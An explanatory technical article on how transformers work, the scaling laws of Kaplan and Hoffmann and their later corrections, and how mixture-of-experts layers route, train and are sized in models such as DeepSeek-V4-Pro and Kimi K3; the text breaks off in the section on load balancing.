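# Mixture-of-experts and transformer scaling: how they work and what they imply for progress toward general AI capability

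## What is a transformer, and what does scaling one mean?

A transformer is a type of neural network that makes predictions from a sequence of items, most often pieces of text. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. These models read text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and give a probability to every token that could come next. Their predictions depend on their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only a small share of their parameters for any one token.

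Scaling a transformer means giving it more parameters, more training text or more computation. Since 2020 researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict how far a model's error falls as these quantities grow. Developers use these formulas to plan very expensive training runs. How much the formulas imply about general ability is more disputed.

### One token's path through the network

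Given the words "The dogs near the tree", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, even though the nearest noun, "tree", is singular.

The model first looks up the embedding of the token "tree", which is a vector, or list of numbers, learned in training. Embeddings had 512 numbers in most of the experiments in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, and they have many thousands in large models today. The later steps don't account for word order on their own, so the model also adds a pattern of numbers that encodes the token's position.

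The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn every token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. For "tree", the model multiplies its query with the key of each token read so far, which gives one score per token, and a high score marks a good match. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

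Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. Suppose that only "dogs" and "tree" had scores worth counting, 2 and 0 after the division. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and most of what attention adds to the vector for "tree" comes from "dogs". That is how the plural gets there. The division by √d_k is a numerical precaution: long vectors produce large scores, and large scores push softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal. A transformer runs several attention operations side by side in each layer (eight in the 2017 model), each with its own matrices, so that one can follow grammatical number while another follows something else.

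The feed-forward network comes next and processes each token separately. In the 2017 design, it multiplies the 512 numbers by a matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 512. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

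### Why it replaced recurrent networks

Before 2017, the standard tool for language was the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It cannot begin step 500 until it has finished step 499. Graphics processors are fast because they do many multiplications at once, so a long chain of dependent steps leaves most of their capacity idle.

A transformer layer processes all positions in a text together. Because the text is already known during training, the model can predict the next token at every position in a single pass, provided that no position can use later ones. Vaswani and colleagues ensured this by masking later tokens, setting their scores to minus infinity so that their weights become zero. The number of sequential operations in a layer is then constant, whereas a recurrent layer needs one for each token. Information also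 travels between any two tokens in one step, which makes long-range links easier to learn. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The model also loses the advantage of parallel prediction when it writes, because it must generate each token before it can predict the next.

The transformer was first tested on translation. The larger 2017 model scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after training for 3.5 days on eight processors. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, had scored 26.4 with about three times the training computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) later compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on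 later tokens, where there was more preceding text to take into account.

### Where the parameters are

In a standard transformer layer, where each token's vector has length d, attention uses four d × d matrices. Three produce the queries, keys and values, and one combines the results, for a total of 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network widens the vector to length 4d and then narrows it back to d, using two matrices of 4d² parameters each, or 8d² in total. A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, two thirds of them in the feed-forward network.

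The rule comes within a tenth of the stated size of Chinchilla, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives Chinchilla 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a total of 70 billion parameters. From the layers and vector size, the rule predicts 64 billion parameters, 43 billion of them in feed-forward networks. It leaves out the embeddings and some smaller pieces.

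The proportions change in very small models, where the vocabulary table takes up a much larger share. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) estimates that embeddings make up half the parameters in a model with about 10 million other parameters. In large models, the feed-forward network is the obvious place to save computation because it holds most of the parameters and processes each token separately. Mixture-of-experts designs therefore replace it with many parallel networks and leave attention unchanged, as in the formal definition in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026).

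### What training costs

Researchers count computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. When a token passes through a dense model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training also runs backwards through the network to find out how each parameter affected the loss. For every matrix this backward pass needs two products of the same size as the original one, the first to carry the error signal to the layer below and the second to work out the change to the matrix itself. That adds 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

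C ≈ 6 × N × D FLOPs.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take almost 19 years to do this, and a thousand such machines would take about a week.

The formula leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which has no parameters of its own. Kaplan and colleagues showed that this omission is small when the text is short relative to 12d. For Chinchilla, the omission is about 2% on passages of 2,048 tokens. The estimate is still rough. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10²³.

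### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (embeddings excluded) on up to 23 billion tokens. When size was the only bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

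The laws also implied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so ten times the computation called for a model about five times larger and about twice the text. Model size got the larger share even though doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why, noting that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. On Kaplan's figures, training a very large model and stopping early therefore took less computation than training a small one to the end. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

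### Compute-optimal training

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, repeated the exercise with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and reached different advice. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model of the text would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs.

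Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D to minimize the loss for a given C. Since C fixes the product of N and D, a larger model must train on less text. The best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and model and data should grow at the same rate. The three methods estimated the exponent at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At Chinchilla's scale, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter.

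The published constants were wrong, although the advice still holds. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a figure in the original paper and noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original researchers confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter.

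With these values, we can use the formula to compare Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla has a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075, which are nearly equal, and a predicted loss of 1.97. Gopher has four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text, so its penalties are 0.050 and 0.132, and its predicted loss is 2.00. Gopher was too large for its training budget, which was nearly the same as Chinchilla's.

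### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann's team had a plausible explanation for why its results differed from those of Kaplan's team, but it does not hold up well. It blamed the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan's team had used one long learning-rate schedule for every run, so models stopped partway looked worse than they would have on a schedule that matched their shorter training.

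Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced the older recipe on web text and got an exponent of 0.84 for model size, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had before a later adjustment brought it to 0.73. Then they changed one thing at a time. Counting the final layer's computation, which the older work had ignored, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because warmup had taken up most of the small models' training. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann had suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size, without decaying the learning rate, they got 0.50.

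Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. When they restricted the Hoffmann formula to the small models of the older study and left out embedding parameters, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. It remains unclear how much of the discrepancy comes from counting and how much from tuning, but both teams found that learning-rate decay was a minor factor, and both supported Hoffmann's exponent. The older advice was an artefact of using small models, and the field followed it for two years.

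### How the formula has held up

Researchers still use the Hoffmann formula. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits it to models of seven sizes, at 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, to compare architectures. The most thorough recent test is *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026). The formula adds a penalty for size to a penalty for data, and so treats the two as independent. Across two large sets of runs, this worked well in the middle of the range but failed when a model was very large or very small for its data. *Skaling* raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, where k = 1 gives the original formula, and the fitted values of k were 0.31 to 0.45. On three runs well beyond the fitted range of the team's own set, the change cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On comparable runs in the other set, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on Hoffmann's original measurements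 the new formula did about as well as the old one.

Two consequences matter more than the accuracy. First, the fitted value of E dropped from 0.45 to 0.03 on one of the sets. Videau and colleagues don't take this as proof that there is no floor, because no run was large enough to tell a floor from a slow decline. E is therefore only a fitted value, and nobody has measured the true limit. Second, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is less settled than the figure of 20 suggests. On that same set of runs, they found that the ratio falls as budgets grow, with the best model size rising roughly as C^0.57, but on their own set their fit has it rising. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gets an exponent of one half from both the first set and Hoffmann's data. Growing parameters and tokens roughly equally looks safe as a rule of thumb, but relying on an exact ratio far beyond the runs used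 to fit it doesn't look safe.

### Why developers go past the optimum

Compute-optimal training minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it afterwards. A dense model with N parameters uses another 2N FLOPs for every token it processes or generates, so a company with many users has a reason to prefer a smaller model that has trained for longer.

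The corrected Hoffmann formula gives a sense of the trade. A model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more computation, and every later token would cost half as much. The extra expense pays for itself after some 2.5 trillion tokens of use. (The figures are approximate, since at around 100 tokens per parameter the formula is moving towards the edge where Videau's team found it unreliable.)

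In practice, developers have trained models on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the compute-optimal number, and that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 10 times the compute-optimal number.

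### Three kinds of scaling

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In current debates, "scaling" can also refer to two later uses of computation.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining trains the model on its own attempts. The model answers a set of problems, and a scorer rates the answers. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum or runs the code, or a second model trained on human judgements. Training then makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. More computation allows more attempts and more rounds of adjustment. This stage has no fixed text to predict, so the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann cannot be used to estimate the effect of the extra computation.

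Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, for example to write a long chain of reasoning before the final reply, or to make several attempts and pick one. It doesn't change the model's parameters. For a dense model of 70 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is tiny compared with training but is needed again for every question. Test-time compute is often combined with reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. A claim that "scaling is slowing" or "scaling still works" may be true of one kind of scaling and false of another.

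### Loss and capability

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. Predicting most of those tokens requires knowledge of spelling, grammar and common phrases, and very few depend on whether the model can carry out a proof. A skill can therefore improve a great deal while the average hardly moves. A small gain in accuracy per step can also produce a large gain on tasks with many steps. If a solution needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 8% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 61%.

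Chinchilla and Gopher are a useful case because they had similar designs, data and budgets. By the formula, their losses differ by less than 0.03. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it did worse on four of 62 tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Single-task scores are noisy, so these results are weak evidence that formal reasoning lags behind, but better evidence that a lower loss does not guarantee progress on every task. Some properties did not improve with the lower loss. For example, the two models wrote toxic text unprompted at nearly the same rate.

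Loss and ability are nonetheless linked. Chinchilla improved on the great majority of tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues found that as loss fell on the training text, it fell in parallel on books and encyclopaedia articles from outside it. But a scaling law predicts only the loss. Predicting a particular ability takes separate evidence about how that ability varies with loss, and after reinforcement learning or with more test-time compute, the pretraining loss is no longer enough to judge what the system can do.

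## How does a mixture-of-experts layer work?

A mixture-of-experts layer contains parallel feed-forward networks called experts. For each token, a small learned component called the router scores the experts and selects a few, and only those run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, has 384 experts to select from in each layer and uses six of them for each token.

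### Scoring, selecting and summing

Suppose that attention has finished and a token's vector x, with d numbers, reaches the router. The router holds one learned vector of the same length for each of the N experts. To score expert i, it multiplies that expert's vector e_i with x, number by number, and adds up the results:

s_i = e_i · x

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T. Softmax turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

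g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j in T} exp(s_j)

Each selected expert then processes x. The layer multiplies each output by its weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the residual stream:

y = x + Σ_{i in T} g_i E_i(x)

For example, a layer with four experts and k = 2 might give them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 for a token. The layer keeps the two with the highest scores, which are the first and second. Raising e to their scores gives 7.39 and 2.72, which total 10.11, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert's output vector has 0.4 in some position and the second's has −0.2, the layer's output in that position is 0.73 × 0.4 − 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.24. The layer doesn't run the third and fourth experts for this token, which saves computation.

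Models convert scores to weights in different ways. *LatentMoE*, described later in this section, applies softmax to all the scores before selecting experts. Here that would give the two selected experts weights of 0.64 and 0.23, and the rest of the weight would be lost with the unselected experts. Kimi K3, another large open-weight model, passes each score separately through a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1, and then divides the selected values by their total. That would give 0.55 and 0.45, a much more even mix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a switch from the sigmoid to the square root of a function called softplus. All of these functions rise with the score, so the same two experts are selected under each of them. The selection changes only if the designers add a separate correction to the scores, as many do to even out how often the experts are used.

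### How the router learns

Training adjusts each parameter based on how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A tiny change in the scores almost always leaves the same two experts selected, so the selection step gives training no slope to follow. At the rare points where the selection changes, the output jumps, so there is no slope there either.

The router learns through the weights, which do change smoothly. Let h_i be the rate at which the loss would fall if the layer added a little more of expert i's output. Differentiating the equations above shows that training pushes the score s_i in proportion to

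g_i × (h_i − h̄)

where h̄ is the weighted average of h over the selected experts. A selected expert's score therefore rises if its output helped more than the average of the selected group, and falls if it helped less. Suppose that in the example h is 0.5 for the first expert and −0.1 for the second, whose output made the prediction slightly worse. The weighted average is 0.34. The push on the first score is 0.73 × 0.16, or about +0.12, and the push on the second is about −0.12.

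This token doesn't change the third expert's score, because that expert produced no output to evaluate. But if similar tokens keep lowering the second expert's score, that score eventually drops below 0.1 and the third expert takes its place. From then on, the third expert's output affects its score. Adjusting the weights therefore also changes which experts are selected.

This way of learning which experts to select is imperfect because the router gets no signal about how well an unselected expert would have done, so a good expert with a low score can stay unused. The early sparse designs added random noise to the scores so that experts just below the cutoff were occasionally selected. Another problem arises when k = 1. With softmax over the selected experts only, a single expert always has a weight of 1, so h_i equals h̄ and the router gets no training signal from the prediction. A layer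 that selects one expert has to compute its weight differently, for example with softmax over all the experts.

The experts learn from the same backward pass. Each expert gets a training signal only from the tokens that the router sends to it (*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, on the engineering blog codepointer). An expert that gets few tokens improves slowly and then receives even fewer, so developers need ways to spread tokens evenly across the experts during training.

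### What an expert is

An expert is a set of two or three matrices inside one layer, trained from the first step along with the rest of the model. Despite the name, nobody assigns it a subject such as law or chemistry, and no router reads the question and calls the right specialist. Any division of labour among the experts comes from the feedback described above, and it need not match any category a person would use.

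The router selects experts for every token. Each layer has its own router and its own pool of experts, so expert 1 in one layer is unrelated to expert 1 in the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and selects six experts in each, for a total of 366 selections per token.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has 46.7 billion parameters, although its name suggests eight models of 7 billion each, or 56 billion in all. The total is lower because the eight experts in each layer share the same attention and vocabulary tables. The experts are parts of one model, and none of them could produce a sentence alone.

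*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "expert" in an unrelated sense, to mean a complete model with an assigned subject. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate copies of V4 for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The router does not choose between these copies.

### How the design developed

The mixture-of-experts idea is much older than the transformer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a single-author survey written with the help of the AI tool Codex, describes its history as a series of bottlenecks in which each fix exposes the next problem. The real history was probably less tidy, but this account explains why today's layers look as they do.

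Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced the basic form in 1991. They wanted a network whose parts, called experts, could each fit a different region of the input, because a single network struggles to fit them all at once. A gating network, the forerunner of the router, set a weight for each expert, and the output was the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Because all the experts usually ran on every input, doubling their number doubled the computation, which made the method impractical for very large models.

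In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made the layer sparse by using only the top k experts for each input. The number of parameters could then grow with the number of experts, N, while the experts' computation grew only with k. This discrete choice of experts led to the use of noise in the routing, extra loss terms that keep experts in use, and limits on how many tokens one expert may accept.

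The next obstacle was that a model of this kind is too large for one processor. GShard, from Google in 2020, put experts in the feed-forward position of a transformer, with k = 2. It spread them across 2,048 processors to train a multilingual model of more than 600 billion parameters. Each layer of experts sends a token to the processors that hold the experts chosen for it, runs those experts there, and sends the results back. This method is called expert parallelism, and large mixture-of-experts models still use it.

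Switch Transformer, also from Google, cut k to 1 in 2021. Sending each token to only one expert reduces communication and simplifies the program. Li lists two drawbacks. The layer can no longer combine experts, and when the router chooses poorly, there is no second expert to reduce the effect. The large models of 2026 instead use six or more experts per token.

Although Mixtral introduced no new mechanism, Li includes it because it showed that an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, with eight large experts and k = 2, could work in a general-purpose language model that outsiders could download and run.

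DeepSeekMoE, published by DeepSeek in January 2024, introduced two changes to improve how these layers organise what they learn, and most large open-weight models have since adopted them in some form. The first is to split each expert into several smaller ones and select proportionally more of them. A layer that uses 2 of its 16 experts for each token has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and the layer uses 8 of the resulting 64, the parameters and computation stay the same, but there are about 4.4 billion possible sets, so the router can choose a combination that fits each token much more closely. Current models use these smaller experts, which are called fine-grained experts. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large South Korean model in which an ordinary feed-forward network has 18,432 internal units and each expert has 2,048. Each token uses nine experts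 in a layer, which together have as many units as the ordinary network.

The number of possible expert combinations shows that the layer has room to specialise, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Many combinations are nearly interchangeable, and training uses only a small fraction of them, so the number doesn't measure the layer's quality.

The second change is the shared expert, which every token uses regardless of the router. Without one, any skill that nearly all tokens need, such as basic grammar, has to be learned again in expert after expert, because a token that goes to expert 5 cannot draw on expert 2. A shared expert sees all the tokens, so common skills tend to settle there and leave the routed experts free for rarer ones. With shared experts, the layer's output becomes

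y = x + Σ_{shared} E_j(x) + Σ_{i in T} g_i E_i(x)

As codepointer notes, this division is only a tendency that the program does not enforce. A shared expert is also not essential. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has none and uses 8 of 128 fine-grained experts. Its developers balance the use of experts over very large batches of text and let common skills form among the routed experts.

Since then, most of the growth has come from adding experts. An experimental design called PEER uses more than a million tiny experts. It searches for the best ones with an index, because scoring them all would take too long.

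### Other ways to match tokens with experts

All the designs so far use token choice, in which the router selects experts separately for each token. The scores form a table with a row for each token in a batch and a column for each expert, and the router takes the k highest scores in each row. Most tokens in a batch can therefore end up with the same expert.

Expert choice, another proposal from Google, has each expert select its highest-scoring tokens instead of the reverse. With 8 tokens, 4 experts and an average of 2 experts per token, each expert takes exactly 4 tokens. No expert is idle or overloaded, which token choice achieves only with additional mechanisms. The number of experts per token varies, so some tokens may get all four experts and others none, in which case their vectors pass through the layer unchanged.

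When experts choose their tokens, whether an expert takes a particular token depends on which other tokens compete for the place. During training, these include later tokens in the same passage. A model that generates text one token at a time doesn't have the later tokens yet, so it can't make the choice it was trained to make. BASE Layers, a related method that solves for the best overall assignment in which every expert gets an equal share of tokens, has the same problem. Li says this mismatch is why neither method displaced token choice in language models.

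Hash routing replaces the learned router with a fixed function that maps each entry in the vocabulary to a set of experts. The selection takes almost no computation and cannot drift or collapse during training. But it ignores context, so "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. It also concentrates all occurrences of a very common word on one set of experts. DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first three layers, near the position where the previous version had ordinary feed-forward networks. A plausible reason is that context matters less there. After one or two rounds of attention, a token's vector still mostly reflects which token it is, so a learned router would have little other information to use.

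Soft mixing is the 1991 method, in which every expert contributes according to its weight. It is the easiest to train, because the output changes smoothly with every score and every expert gets a training signal from every token. But it loses the saving from running only a few experts, so in DeepSeek-V4-Pro each token would use all 385 experts in a layer instead of 7, which is 55 times the expert computation.

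### Adding up DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active, meaning that the model uses them to process a given token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. Readers can reconstruct both figures from the published configuration.

The model has 61 layers, all with experts, and works with vectors of 7,168 numbers. Each layer has 384 routed experts and 1 shared expert, all with 3,072 internal units. An expert has three matrices where the 2017 design had two. Two of them each widen or narrow the vector to 3,072 numbers, the layer multiplies the two results together after passing one through a simple function, and the third matrix returns the product to 7,168. One expert therefore has

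3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66.1 million parameters.

The 385 experts in a layer have 25.4 billion parameters, and 61 such layers have 1.55 trillion. Each token uses 7 experts per layer, 6 routed and 1 shared, for a total of 462 million parameters per layer and 28.2 billion across all 61 layers.

The other active parameters, almost 21 billion, are outside the experts, and most of them are in attention. The largest parts of attention in each layer are a matrix of about 101 million parameters that produces the queries, and two sets of matrices, of 67 and 117 million, that combine the results of 128 parallel attention operations into one vector. With the smaller parts included, attention has between 300 and 330 million parameters per layer, or roughly 19 billion in all. Most of the rest are in the two vocabulary matrices, at the start and end of the model, which cover about 128,000 tokens.

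| Part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Parameters held (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention (estimate) | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Vocabulary matrices (estimate) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1,572.7 | 49.5 |

The first sum rounds to the reported 1.6 trillion. The second is slightly above the reported 49 billion, but the total depends on what is counted. For example, each token uses only one row of the first vocabulary matrix, and leaving that matrix out gives 48.6 billion. The same method works for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 256 routed experts of width 2,048. Its experts hold 278 billion of its 284 billion parameters and account for 7.6 billion of the 13 billion active ones.

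Experts make up almost 99% of V4-Pro's parameters, but only 57% of the parameters a token uses. Attention makes up about 1% of the total and 39% of what a token uses. Cutting the number of selected experts from six to three would halve the active parameters in the routed experts, but the model would still have about 37 billion active parameters.

A sparsity figure needs to specify whether it counts parameters or routed experts. For any one token, V4-Pro uses about 1 in 32 of its parameters (97% unused) and 1 in 64 of its routed experts (98.4% unused), so the second share is about half the first.

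### Narrower experts in Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). For each token, each of K3's mixture-of-experts layers uses 16 of its 896 routed experts, plus 2 shared experts. The routed experts work on a compressed version of the token.

The compression comes from *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a design from the chip maker Nvidia that addresses what limits an expert layer in practice. Processors spend most of their time reading expert weights from memory when a system serves few users at once, and sending token vectors to one another when it serves many. Both tasks take longer as the vector that an expert receives gets longer. So the layer first multiplies x by a matrix W_down that shortens it, the experts work on the short vector, and a second matrix W_up restores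 the sum of their outputs to full length. All the experts in the layer share these two matrices.

Halving the vector's length halves the size of each expert and the data sent to it. Designers can keep that reduction, or they can double both the number of experts and the number selected (k), which brings computation and data transfer back to about their original levels. Elango and colleagues recommend the doubling. They argue that what a layer can compute depends on the total internal width of the selected experts, which doubles with k, and that a larger pool allows more combinations of experts. They expect a limit, because a vector that is too short loses information the task needs. In their training runs, with models of up to 95 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, the design was consistently more accurate than a standard layer with the same computation and number of parameters.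 However, Nvidia was testing its own invention, and the runs were far smaller than K3's.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, a paper by engineers at Alibaba on running the model faster, write out K3's version in full. In simplified notation, the layer computes

W_up · norm( Σ_{i in T} g_i E_i(W_down x) ) + Σ_{shared} E_j(x)

W_down shortens the vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The 16 selected experts, each with 3,072 internal units, process the shortened vector, and the layer sums their outputs using the router's weights. "Norm" rescales the sum to a standard size before W_up returns it to 7,168 numbers. The original Nvidia design doesn't have this rescaling step. According to codepointer, Moonshot added it because a routed token would otherwise pass through about four matrix multiplications in a row with nothing to stop the numbers from growing. The shared experts skip the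 compression and read the full vector.

The router also reads the full vector, although accounts differ. According to codepointer, K3 shortens the vector before the router runs. But Li and colleagues describe a router that maps all 7,168 numbers directly to 896 scores, and Elango and colleagues define the original design the same way. Li and colleagues, who are engineers at Alibaba, are the more reliable source because they had to reproduce the layer's arithmetic for their program. The difference matters somewhat because a router that reads the full vector can choose experts using details that the compression removes.

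A routed expert in K3 has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or 33 million, parameters, exactly half as many as an expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so 92 have experts. The routed experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters in total, and a token uses 48.6 billion of them. The shared experts add 12.2 billion active parameters, and the compression matrices and routers add 5.3 billion. That leaves about 38 billion of the reported 104 billion active parameters for attention, the dense layer and the vocabulary. At full width, the 896 experts in each layer would have held 5.4 trillion parameters in total.

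It is harder to tell how much K3 gains from this. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over its predecessor, Kimi K2, but that figure combines the effects of the new expert layer, new forms of attention, a new way of connecting layers, and better data and training recipes.

### Sizes of current models

The table lists some large mixture-of-experts models released up to August 2026. All are open-weight except possibly A.X K2, which is included because its developers published its full configuration. *Kimi K2* (2025), the developers' report on that model, rounds its sizes to 1 trillion and 32 billion, so the table uses Li's more exact figures.

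| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts used | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 1 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 | 1 |
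| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 8 of 128 | 0 |

Expert counts alone are a poor guide to a model's size or the computation it needs. For each token, Kimi K3 uses a smaller fraction of its routed experts than Kimi K2 (1.8% against 2.1%) but a larger fraction of its parameters, because its attention and shared experts account for more of the computation. K3 has less than three times K2's total parameters but more than three times its active parameters.

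## How are the experts kept in balance during training?

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a failure that researchers call routing collapse. The experts are random at the start of training, so which ones score highest at first depends on small chance differences. Those experts receive more tokens and improve by training on them, so the router raises their scores and sends them even more. This feedback loop leaves the other experts further and further behind.

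The loop can run quickly. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small models with 32 routed experts per layer, four of them selected for each token. In runs that used Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, without any balancing, the busiest expert in the first expert layer soon received 7.7 to 7.9 times its fair share of tokens. The maximum is 8 times, when every token uses that expert.

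Collapse wastes parameters. If the same six experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took every token, the other 378 in each layer would go unused, and together they hold about 1.5 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Milder imbalance wastes hardware time, because large models spread their experts over many processors and a layer can't finish until its busiest processor does. If an expert alone on its processor gets three times the average load, processors with average loads sit idle for about two thirds of that step. Developers therefore use load balancing to keep the number of tokens per expert roughly equal.

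### A penalty for uneven loads

GShard and Switch Transformer added a penalty, called an auxiliary loss, to the ordinary training loss. For Switch, which sends each token to one expert, the penalty is

α × N × Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that went to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gave expert i over the same tokens, and α is a small coefficient.

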